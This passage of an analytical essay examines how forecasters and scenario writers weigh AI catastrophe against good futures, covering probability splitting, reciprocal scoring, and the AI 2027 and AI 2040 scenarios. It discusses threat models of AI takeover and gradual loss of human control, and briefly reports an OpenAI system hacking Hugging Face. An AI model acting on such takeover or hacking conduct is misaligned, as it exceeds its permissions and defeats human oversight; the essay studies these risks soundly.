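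This step also helps in forecasting good outcomes more than catastrophe, because there are decades of data on poverty and lifespan but none on AI takeover. Forecasters should disclose that gap and give catastrophe a wider range, rather than treat the lack of data as evidence of safety.

### Write the best case for the opposite outcome

Once people settle on an estimate, they tend to look for reasons to keep it. Somebody who expects catastrophe should therefore write the strongest argument they can for a good future, and an optimist should write the strongest argument they can for catastrophe.

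The evidence for this step is mixed. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with 1,968 participants, debiasing reduced the influence of a number people had just seen. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, considering the opposite had small effects on some ratings of a company's supplier and none on others. For example, people who had seen a high earlier rating put their chance of using the supplier again at 68% after considering the opposite, compared with 74% without it. Some of the 293 participants in *What happened and what proves you wrong?* were told to try to disprove their own beliefs about a police case, but they judged an innocent suspect's guilt no more accurately than the others. One suggested reason is that short instructions are too weak to change a firm belief.

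Even when a forecast changes, the argument may not be the reason. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* points out that people who consider an opposing possibility may just move their estimate towards the middle. This is a particular problem for rare events, because it would raise a 2% forecast whether or not the argument was good.

A panel can check for this by having half its members write the case for catastrophe and the other half the case for a good future. If the arguments matter, the two halves' forecasts should move in opposite directions. If both halves raise a 2% forecast of catastrophe, they are probably just drifting towards the middle of the probability scale. Members should write down two or three reasons rather than a vivid picture or a long list, because people who struggle to imagine an outcome, or to list reasons for it, may take that difficulty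 as a sign that the outcome is unlikely.

### An invented example

Suppose a panel forecasts the state of the world in 2100 and gives catastrophe 5%, a good outcome 40% and mixed outcomes 55%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The panel then splits catastrophe into four routes that can't overlap: AI systems seize control, people use AI to kill nearly everyone, people lose control gradually, and any other route. Its estimates for the four add up to 14%. It also splits the good outcome into three, for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and those estimates add up to 60%.

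With both sides split, the total is 14 + 60 + 55 = 129%. To get back to 100%, the panel divides every figure by 1.29, compared with 1.09 when only catastrophe is split.

| What the panel split | Total before rescaling | Catastrophe | Good | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| Catastrophe only | 109% | 13% | 37% | 50% |
| Catastrophe and good | 129% | 11% | 47% | 43% |

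(Rounding makes the last row add up to 101%.)

The panel's probability of catastrophe more than doubled from one row to the next, although the panel learned no new facts. Splitting good outcomes as well removed only a small part of the rise, because splitting multiplied the figure for catastrophe by 2.8 and the figure for good outcomes by only 1.5. Small probabilities have more room to grow when they are split. The probability of catastrophe would return to 5% only if the figures for good and mixed outcomes also grew 2.8 times.

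The panel hasn't finished, because it still treats mixed outcomes as a single category. If splitting them raised their total from 55% to 77%, the probability of catastrophe would drop to about 9%. A forecaster who wanted a lower number could get 4% by splitting only the good outcome.

An honest report would give each figure with the method that produced it, such as "We estimated the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 5% when we split no outcomes, 13% when we split only catastrophe, and 11% when we split both catastrophe and good outcomes. We have not split mixed outcomes." Readers can then see that the estimate can more than double depending on the method. The panel should not publish 13% alone or average the three figures as if they were independent estimates.

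The true risk could easily be outside the range from 5% to 13%, which is not a confidence interval. It isn't obvious which end is more accurate. Splitting may have reminded the panel of a route it had overlooked, in which case the higher number is an improvement, or it may have inflated the panel's estimates for routes it had already considered. The panel could find out which effect is more common by forecasting a few hundred events that could happen within a year, both whole and split, and seeing which set of forecasts scores better.

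### Near-term indicators

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for a long time. Forecasters can instead look for questions that will be settled by 2030 and whose answers ought to change their minds about 2100.

For an indicator to be useful, it has to be both informative and reasonably likely. Take a forecaster who gives catastrophe 5% and thinks a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If the sign would raise the forecast to 13%, its absence has to lower the forecast to 3%, because

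0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%.

A forecaster who says "13% if it appears, and still 5% if it doesn't" has made a mistake, because those answers imply a probability of 6.6% today. The same check works for good outcomes.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimate of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how much they would learn from some of these questions and from popular AI questions on forecasting sites. Among the questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The best question in the whole set was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. Its answer would be about 6% as informative as learning whether AI will cause extinction, compared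 with 0.28% for the best question from the forecasting sites.

Eight people are a small sample, and the method took a lot of work. It also started from extinction, so 20% of its questions were about harms from AI, compared with 7% on the forecasting sites. That suited its purpose, but a forecaster who wants balance needs a second set of interviews that starts from a good outcome. Experts might say, for instance, that they would become more hopeful if drugs that AI had helped to design sharply reduced death rates in the poorest countries by 2030.

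It can also be unclear whether an indicator should raise or lower the estimated risk. The experts in these interviews thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems had, for example, frozen the assets of 1% of a country's people for over a year. A reader objected that such a shock might reduce the risk by making governments act. In the collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts, the concerned group expected to be less worried after AI incidents that killed many people, mostly for that reason. Forecasters therefore have to write down beforehand whether each indicator would raise or lower their estimate, because otherwise they can treat any result as confirmation.

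Forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that better methods might improve only forecasts that look one to five years ahead, though they think even that could save a very large number of lives.

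### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely an outcome is if something else happens first. For example, forecasters might be asked, "How likely is catastrophe if governments adopt strict AI rules by 2030, and how likely if they don't?" The difference between their two answers doesn't measure what the rules would achieve, because governments may adopt strict rules after something has already gone badly wrong. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains this problem using mask mandates. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster can expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even while believing that masks save lives.

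They suggest asking instead what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same for the moment. The difference between that forecast and the forecast without the policy is an estimate of the policy's effect. The estimate is still only an opinion, because nobody will ever observe the world both with and without the policy.

*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people who disagree about AI often see the world in different terms, so one list of conditions can miss what they disagree about. It suggests borrowing the other person's breakdown of the problem and filling in one's own probabilities. Someone who expects humans to lose influence gradually could do this with a list of steps to a sudden takeover, and would find that their main worry isn't on it.

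### Reciprocal scoring

Organisers can score forecasters without waiting for the outcome by measuring how well they predict each other's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, they recruit people with good records, divide them into two separate groups, and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. If everybody expects the other group to work hard and judge well, each person's best strategy is to work out the most accurate answer.

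In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, share prices and temperatures. They told one group that the five people closest to the true values would each win $100. In a second group, which used reciprocal scoring, the prizes went to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group entered a random draw. On the main measure of accuracy, the first two groups were practically equal and both clearly beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against the truth.

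The result shows that predicting what experts will say can motivate people just as well as predicting facts. But all the questions had answers within a month, so it doesn't show that the method works for forecasts about 2100.

Karger and colleagues also show how rewarding forecasters for agreeing could fail. In their example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if they all agree. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once they agree on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer. If everybody knows that one of the three always does the serious work, and that serious work leads everyone to the same figure, only 500 million is stable. Forecasters asked about AI catastrophe could quickly find the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers and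 settle on it without thinking about the question.

A shared bias is a greater problem here. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares both about the truth and about the prize. If *x* is the forecaster's own estimate, *m* the answer they expect from the others, *α* how much they care about the truth and *π* how much the prize matters, their best answer is

(*αx* + *πm*) / (*α* + *π*).

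Suppose a forecaster believes catastrophe has a 5% chance but expects the others to say 9% because the story is vivid. If the prize for matching the others matters to them three times as much as accuracy, their best answer is (5 + 3 × 9) / 4 = 8%, so a forecaster who had noticed the bias would report a number close to the biased one instead of their own estimate.

Karger and colleagues reply that we shouldn't expect biased answers from people with strong records. That is convincing for questions like those on which the forecasters earned their records, but much less so for extinction, because accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to long-run views in the 2022 tournament. Organisers can reduce the problem by also asking each person for their own estimate, with no prize attached, and publishing both numbers.

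### Do AI forecasters lean one way?

AI models can make thousands of forecasts cheaply, so forecasters could use them to test many wordings of a question in an afternoon. This helps only if the models aren't biased themselves.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models about 60 everyday situations, such as whether somebody would pass an exam. Each model estimated the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure. They scored the answers by

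P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

and called a model optimistic if its average was above zero. Fourteen models were, by 4 to 17 points. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, came out as pessimistic, by about 5 and 8 points.

These labels are misleading. The formula equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so a model that overestimates failure gets the same "optimistic" score as one that overestimates success. A model that gave a fair coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails would score zero. The score shows that most models' two probabilities add up to more than 100%, but not which of them is too high. Cho and Koshiyama say that one model, GPT-5.4-mini, inflated the probabilities of both good and bad outcomes. It is therefore still unclear whether AI forecasters lean towards good or bad outcomes.

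They also found that when the text stated a base rate, every model repeated it and the inconsistency disappeared, which is a good reason to put base rates in the question. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism removed only about a third of its 10-point excess. A single sentence of good or bad news about the situation changed GPT-5.4's estimates by about 20 points and Sonnet's by 26, so anyone who gives a model a page describing a catastrophe before asking for a probability should expect it to affect the answer.

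To detect a real bias toward good or bad outcomes, researchers need events whose outcomes are already known. If a model's forecasts for a set of good events average 60% and only half of the events happen, the forecasts are too optimistic about good events of that kind. Researchers then need to run the same check on bad events, which requires a balanced set of questions.

Models can write such questions in bulk, and other models can discard the ones that are unclear or impossible to resolve. McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models to make their expensive interview method cheaper. But a large set can still be unbalanced, because questions that models write from the news will cover the same topics as the news. Organisers could require a question about a benefit for every question about a harm, with the same date, type and rough likelihood, and have people check a sample. Nobody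 seems to have tested whether this rule produces balanced sets when AI writes the questions.

### Why not just discount catastrophe?

Forecasters ought to measure how much, if at all, vivid stories inflate fear of AI before they correct for it, rather than assume a bias and halve every forecast of catastrophe. If the bias is small, or if experts predict something too close to a normal year, as economists do with recessions, halving makes the forecast worse.

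It is also unclear which estimate to halve. The invented panel gave three figures for catastrophe, which would become 2.5%, 5.5% and 6.5%. Halving would also reduce the concerned experts' 20% to 10% and the sceptics' 0.12% to 0.06%, but the two groups can't both have been too high by a factor of two.

Forecasters' known errors go in different directions. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress but were too hopeful about clean technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Lowering the probabilities of bad outcomes would not have corrected either mistake.

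To correct its forecasts, a panel should use its own record. Suppose it gave 100 bad events an average chance of 12% and eight of them happened. If the events were independent, chance alone would often produce a gap of that size, so the panel couldn't conclude that it had been too pessimistic. It would need several hundred more such events to justify lowering its forecasts by a third, and even then only for events of the same kind. It couldn't tell from that record whether its forecast of extinction by 2100 is too high, so it should leave that forecast unchanged and publish the record beside it.

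## How can scenario planners treat good futures as carefully as bad ones?

Most people learn about the future of AI from stories, which rarely include probabilities, and never see a forecasting panel's numbers. The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, has written one long scenario in which AI destroys humanity and another in which things go well. The team wrote them for different purposes and in different ways.

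### A forecast with two endings

The group published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its story, AI companies automate their own research in 2027, and AI soon becomes far more capable than people. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, American developers pause at the last minute to make their systems safe. Humanity survives, but a very small number of people end up with enormous power.

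Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director and a former OpenAI researcher, told Lawfare that the scenario was the team's best guess, at each point, of what would most likely happen next. The team finished the catastrophic ending first, then took several iterations to write a more hopeful one. A reviewer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute still thought the hopeful ending contained "wildly optimistic miracles".

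So the team reached the catastrophe by asking what came next, and the hopeful ending by looking for events that would prevent a catastrophe. Only the first method is forecasting. The bad ending therefore seems more realistic partly because of how it was produced, though this doesn't mean the forecast was wrong.

The method also has a flaw, because always following the likeliest step doesn't necessarily lead to the likeliest ending. Here is an example with invented numbers. Governments have a 60% chance of racing and a 40% chance of cooperating. A race ends in catastrophe 55% of the time, and cooperation 5% of the time. A writer who takes the likelier branch each time will write about a race that ends in catastrophe. But the overall probability of catastrophe is only

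0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 5% = 35%.

A good ending is nearly twice as likely as the one in the story. With other numbers, the same method could produce a story with a good ending even when catastrophe is likely. A planner can avoid this mismatch by estimating the probability of each ending across all the branches before choosing which one to write.

Kokotajlo didn't want anybody to aim for the hopeful ending either, and called it a "terrifying path" in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. By then, the team had described a future that people survive but had not described one it would recommend.

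### A good future with odds attached

That came in July 2026 with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, whose full title adds "Plan A". The launch announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises the story year by year:

- In 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the American presidential election.
- In 2029 the new president proposes that the United States and China stop racing and check each other's compliance. China accepts, and most other countries join.
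- In 2032 the American economy grows by about 50%. Fees on computing power and robots pay for a dividend of $45,000 to every American adult, which rises to about $1 million by 2035.
- In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the countries stop making it more capable while they work out how to trust it.
- In 2040 people hand over so much to AI that they could no longer shut it all down, and the careful development of superintelligence resumes.

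Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

The authors don't expect Plan A to happen. Hamamoto reports that five of them put its chance at 3% to 15%, and Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* gives the same range. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report 5% to 20%, but for Plan A "or something like it", which includes more possible futures. Kokotajlo raised his estimate from 15% to 18% in the summer of 2026, after an OpenAI system hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

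Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

The team put at least as much work into the good future, *AI 2040*, as into the bad one, *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is about 50 pages long. The printable version of *AI 2040* is 90, and more than a dozen supplements explain the details. Once the world ends, a scenario no longer has to explain how its institutions work, but *AI 2040* had to explain who pays people when they lose their jobs and what happens if one country cheats.

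### Expected, desired or conceded

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was a part-time consultant on *AI 2040* and suggested improvements to its plan. He thinks it is an optimistic forecast, somewhere between an ordinary forecast and a set of recommendations. This form can show how the parts of a good future might fit together. But readers can't tell which parts the authors want, which they are indifferent to, and which they dislike but included for realism.

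Ngo's main example is the handover in the title, in which humanity gives control to AI in 2040. The reader can't tell whether this is the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to persuade people to accept. Ngo would prefer a far slower handover. The story goes from a science of alignment in 2038 to a transfer of power in 2040, and he doubts ordinary people could understand and consent to such a change in two years.

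According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the authors would also prefer a slower handover. Ngo had guessed that they might, but nobody could have learned it from the story. Mowshowitz adds that many readers had the same difficulty.

One remedy is to label each element as expected, desired or conceded. "Expected" means that the authors think it would happen, given what came before. "Desired" means that they want it, whether or not it is likely. "Conceded" means that they would prefer something else but don't think they can get it. Here is how some elements of *AI 2040* would probably be labelled, judging by what the people who worked on it have said:

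| Element | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The United States proposes a deal | Desired | The authors recommend it but think it unlikely |
| China accepts | Expected, if asked | China shares some of the fears and is losing the race |
| People outside the United States receive much smaller dividends | Conceded | The authors call this a concession to politics and don't consider it fair |
| The handover comes as early as 2040 | Conceded | The authors would prefer a slower one |
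| AI becomes superintelligent soon after the handover | None of the three | It keeps the story moving |

The last reason comes from Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he says that the rapid leap after the handover is "just for narrative flow", and that if the AI systems wanted until 2100 to be sure of safety, people should give them that time. Planners therefore need a fourth label, for anything they include only for the sake of the story.

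Thomas Larsen, who led the project, has pointed readers to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. But Mowshowitz's account of confused readers suggests that a separate document isn't enough, and that the labels should appear next to the events. Planners could test this by giving half of a group of readers a labelled version and the other half an unlabelled one, then asking everyone what the authors want. If the labels work, readers of the labelled version should match the authors' own answers much more closely.

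Catastrophic scenarios also need labels showing which details are predictions. A writer may expect AI to escape human control but choose the date, the villain and the final weapon only to make the story vivid. Without labels, some readers will reject the whole warning because the weapon sounds silly, and others will remember the weapon as a prediction.

### Can people picture AI going well?

Alexander thinks good futures are worth writing because people "can't even visualize what AI going well could look like". He asks what it would take to tell our children honestly that we rose to the occasion, and suspects that most people have no answer. He considers this a practical problem, because a government has to know what it is aiming for, whether it wants to regulate AI or just react to events.

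He offers no survey to support this claim, which is probably too strong. Most people can name a disease they would like AI to cure, but they lack an account of how the good things would fit together and how the world would get there. *AI 2040* provides one. Nate Soares, who doubts the plan would work as written, called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had ever seen.

The reactions that Mowshowitz collected also suggest that a detailed picture can impress people who accept its premises, at least for the sake of argument, without converting those who can't. Andy Masley, an early reviewer, was surprised at how hard it was to find flaws in the conclusions once he had assumed rapid progress and good government, but he remained agnostic about those assumptions. The journalist Timothy Lee, who doesn't think that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, found the whole picture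 so implausible that he didn't know where to start. These are a few public comments, so they are weak evidence about readers in general.

Alexander says the plan is meant as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician wants to ban data centres, or to loosen safety rules to compete with China, Alexander wants voters to ask where that policy leads and whether the result is as good as Plan A. That is a fair question, but judging proposals this way favours whoever tells the most complete story. Someone who proposes requiring safety tests next year can't describe 2040, but that proposal might be more useful than a bad plan for the next fourteen years. Voters should compare what proposals would change and how likely they are to work, as well as where they lead.

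### Small steps from the present

Holden Karnofsky found that finished utopias strike readers as dull, homogeneous and alien. To avoid this, his essay *Visualizing Utopia* starts with the present world and improves it gradually. Readers don't have to imagine an unfamiliar society all at once, and can judge each change against the world just before it.

*AI 2040* goes year by year, but some of its years contain enormous changes. The scenario includes the phrase "five centuries in five years", and Ngo doubts that anyone wants scientific progress that fast, including most of the people who want AI to speed up. By the mid-2030s, only 8% of Americans have paid work, according to Rodriguez and Cox. These steps are too large for Karnofsky's method to work. To keep the steps gradual, a planner could require that people at each stage be able to understand the next one and refuse it.

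Small steps also let forecasters give each change a probability and multiply them, as Carlsmith did with the steps to catastrophe.

But gradual improvement can still lead to a bad outcome. Each step towards the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could look like an improvement. Planners should therefore ask at every stage whether life has got better and whether people could still go back.

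### Working backwards

In *backcasting*, planners choose a desired future and work back from it to the steps that would lead there. The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method in 1982 in work on energy policy, where forecasts that extended existing trends kept pointing to futures that nobody wanted.

For AI, a panel might begin with a world in 2040 where a newborn can expect at least 80 years in full health and no company or government controls AI alone. That would require several countries to have their own advanced AI companies by perhaps 2035. For that, the leading countries would have to share their research in the early 2030s, and they would do so only if each could check on the others. Somebody would therefore have to build the tools for checking before 2030, which gives the panel a specific project that a government could fund next year.

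Backcasting finds steps that would help, but it doesn't show how likely any of them is. It can also make one route look like the only one, since a panel that has found a chain of steps has little reason to look for another. A planner should work back from the same future by at least two routes. If both routes need the tools for checking, those tools are a safer investment than something only one route needs.

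Engineers work back from disasters in much the same way when they draw fault trees. A team could treat good and bad futures alike by working back from both and comparing the lists. A measure that helps bring about the good future and blocks several routes to the bad one deserves support from people who disagree about which future is more likely.

There is some evidence that backcasting affects what people do afterwards. Jaco Quist, Wil Thissen and Philip Vergragt revisited three Dutch projects from the 1990s that had used it to plan sustainable food and land use. They concluded in 2011 that such exercises can lead to substantial further work five to ten years later, but not automatically.

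### Trying to break the plan

The AI Futures Project calls its method *scenario scrutiny*. The planner writes out in detail what would happen if somebody carried out the plan, and looks for the point where it goes wrong. Kokotajlo thinks that many ambitious plans for AI fail this test. He would also ask people who have no plan, and who say that society will muddle through, to write down what that would look like.

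The method changed *AI 2040* while the team was writing it. They wanted the story to have the United States and China agree to a pause before either had AI that could program better than any human. Then they noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology needed to do so did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. The team said this discovery also changed its priorities for real-world policy.

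Friedman objects that the test leaves out the hardest part. He writes that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't simply assume the political change that the policy depends on, but the team does assume it. Alexander explains that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart the Americans when they have a reason to.

The rule is defensible if the question is whether the plan would work once adopted. But the plan also needs continued political support, because a later president could abandon the deal. Friedman reports that the team's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. In the story, it lasts from 2029 to 2040. A story in which it breaks down would have been almost as likely, and probably more useful to a diplomat.

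Planners could drop the favourable assumptions one at a time. In one version the next president is hostile to the deal, in another the inspectors are incompetent, and in a third the economy grows at only a normal rate. If the good ending still happens in most of these versions, the plan is robust. If it needs every favourable assumption to hold, the planner should say so. The team did consider some failures, such as aggressive cheating by China and the approval of systems that weren't safe.

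Outsiders are more likely than a scenario's authors to find its weak points. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) gathered independent experts for structured feedback when it wrote its AI scenarios. Kokotajlo would like to go further and hold war games, in which somebody has the job of defeating the plan. He says that in one of Japan's war games before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the officer playing the Americans had his fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know the Japanese fleet was coming. The Americans did know, and they won the battle.

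### Scoring every future on the same questions

A story tends to give details on whatever interests its author. A catastrophic scenario may describe military strategy closely and ignore medicine, while a hopeful one does the opposite, so readers can't compare them. The British government's science office avoided this by describing its five scenarios for AI in 2030 along the same axes: how capable AI is, who owns and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

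Those axes are better at describing what shapes a future than how well people live in it. To compare good futures with bad ones, a planner should add outcomes such as healthy life expectancy, poverty and political freedom, and fill in every axis and outcome for every scenario.

*AI 2040* would have some boxes that are easy to fill and others that are almost empty. It gives the dividend in dollars and the number of people with jobs. On social life, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that such things are hard to predict, but that he expected massive disruption, some good and some bad. Political factions would be "totally destroyed and rebuilt", and new ideologies might replace many of the old ones. This leaves open whether people with $1 million a year and no job are happy. The experts who forecast gains in health and wealth without much more life satisfaction would have good reason to ask. Scenario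 writers can use the empty boxes to decide which chapter to write next.

The team has also scored its rival plans against one another. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated how each would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. These are some of the estimates, as Hamamoto reports them:

| Plan | No takeover by misaligned AI | A great future | Chance that the plan happens |
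|---|---|---|---|
| A: a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme by force | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race ahead | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

(The last column is the range across five authors, and its figure for Plan B covers other kinds of sabotage as well.)

The table is useful because it has separate columns for avoiding disaster and for reaching something good. Under Plan A, the two figures differ by 30 percentage points. That gap represents futures in which AI doesn't take over but the result still isn't great, perhaps because a dictator is in charge. A story of extinction or a story of success would leave these futures out.

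Multiplying the last two columns gives the chance that a plan happens and leads to a great future, which is between about 1% and 6% for Plan A and between 2.5% and 5% for Plan D. These figures are rough because they combine Lifland's estimates with the whole group's. Even on the authors' own numbers, much of the chance of a great future comes from a race they would rather avoid, because a race is so much more likely than Plan A. That may be a reason to spend some effort on making a race less dangerous, but it isn't a reason to prefer one, since anyone who could choose would get far better odds from Plan A.

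The scores come from someone who favours Plan A, and Lifland says he is not at all confident in the exact numbers. The comparison does not score Plan S, a complete halt to more capable AI, although Soares would choose that plan. A fairer exercise would score every serious option and have supporters of each plan fill in the whole table, so that readers could see how much, if at all, each group favours its own plan.

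### Aiming for a place with good exits

William MacAskill suggests that planners can aim for *viatopia*, his term for a state of society from which very good futures stay reachable, without having to describe the best future. Such a society would have a very low risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, and a habit of thinking carefully before making important decisions. Aiming for it might be sensible in the same way that a broad education is sensible for a student who doesn't know what career to choose.

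Judging futures by how many options they leave open avoids much of the trouble with describing utopia, because people with conflicting ideals can all want that. It also lets planners judge catastrophe and success by the same standard. Extinction is the worst outcome by this standard because it removes every option, and a permanent dictatorship removes nearly all of them.

By the same standard, the good scenario's ending is a problem. Between 2030 and 2040, *AI 2040* looks much like a viatopia. Many countries share the power that comes from AI, one of the plan's principles is that progress should be reversible, and the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has learned to make AI trustworthy. But after the handover that follows, people could no longer shut AI down. This protects the good future from war and coups if the AI systems are what their makers believe, but the mistake is permanent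 if they aren't. A planner who wanted to keep the ability to change course would end the recommendation before the handover and describe what people would need to know before taking that step.

But Alexander gives several reasons not to stay in the pause for fifty years. Arms agreements tend to break down, as the one between the United States and Russia did. A country could make secret progress on hidden computers. Chips will improve until far more people can build dangerous AI, and in the meantime a nuclear war or an engineered disease could cause a catastrophe. A state with many good exits is therefore worth much less if it can't last, and a scenario about one should give the yearly chance that it collapses.

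Planners cannot easily measure how many good futures remain reachable, but they could check simpler signs, such as whether voters can still remove their government, whether any single group controls the most capable AI, and whether people can still switch it off. These signs show whether a society has lost the ability to change course, though they do not prove that it is heading toward a wonderful future.

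### When a good scenario becomes a campaign

People who write scenarios about good futures usually want them to happen, which affects what they include. Ngo points out that anyone who writes an optimistic forecast has to decide how optimistic to be, and calls this an inherently political choice. The scenario's authors left out a slower transition because they thought it infeasible. But if even the people most worried about AI publish a plan with a handover in 2040, a politician who wants to go more slowly may look unreasonable, and the scenario could then help make the better outcome infeasible.

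Ngo similarly worries that the plan makes a race with China seem natural, because much of it is about how two countries that distrust each other could stop racing. He expects both governments to become cautious for domestic reasons, as AI disrupts their politics. Kokotajlo says the team used this framing because policymakers in Washington already think that way, and concedes that Ngo may be right. Mowshowitz thinks most readers would have dismissed a story without the rivalry as unrealistic. Both sides are arguing about how the scenario will affect its readers, which would hardly matter if it were only a forecast.

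A scenario's summary can do more damage than its full text. Most people will never read 90 pages, and Mowshowitz expects the plan to be reduced to a few sentences about slowing AI down and making a deal with China. One journalist summarized the group as wanting to "slow everything down", even though the economy may double every year in the decade the plan describes. Ngo advised removing all dates after the deal, because the pace should depend on research and on what voters decide. Mowshowitz replies that a story like this needs dates, and that critics would have mocked it for having none. A compromise would be to date the early steps and give each later one a condition instead, such as "after independent tests find the systems trustworthy".

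Planners can also say what evidence would show that their plan isn't needed. Mowshowitz admits that nobody should want Plan A if superintelligence isn't coming. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests that the two sides agree beforehand on events that would settle the matter, such as unemployment above 25%. People who expect no such events could accept the deal, thinking it would never bind them. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would honour it, since people have already rushed past many supposed red lines. Even if he is right, readers could use a list of such events to judge when to take a scenario more or less seriously.

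The AI Futures Project has taken some precautions against being uncritical of its own plan. It published low odds for its recommendation. It also paid Ngo to find problems, asked him to write up the ones that remained, and did not review the result before it appeared alongside the plan. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists Ngo's critique among the constructive ones. Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, had complained that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. The team replies that he has misrepresented the plan.

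Criticism has since changed the team's recommendations. In *AI 2040*, almost nothing important happens until the deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he regretted this, and he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those rules. The team published tentative proposals for domestic rules that month.

It is much less clear that the scenarios have changed what governments do. Millions of people read *AI 2027*, including the American vice president, JD Vance, and Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. This shows that officials are listening. After *AI 2040* appeared, about a thousand employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development. Kokotajlo found this very encouraging, but the Hugging Face incident happened at around the same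 time and could explain the petition just as well. Better evidence would be a law or budget rewritten because a scenario exposed a gap in it. The authors revised their own plan in this way when they found that neither country could check on the other.
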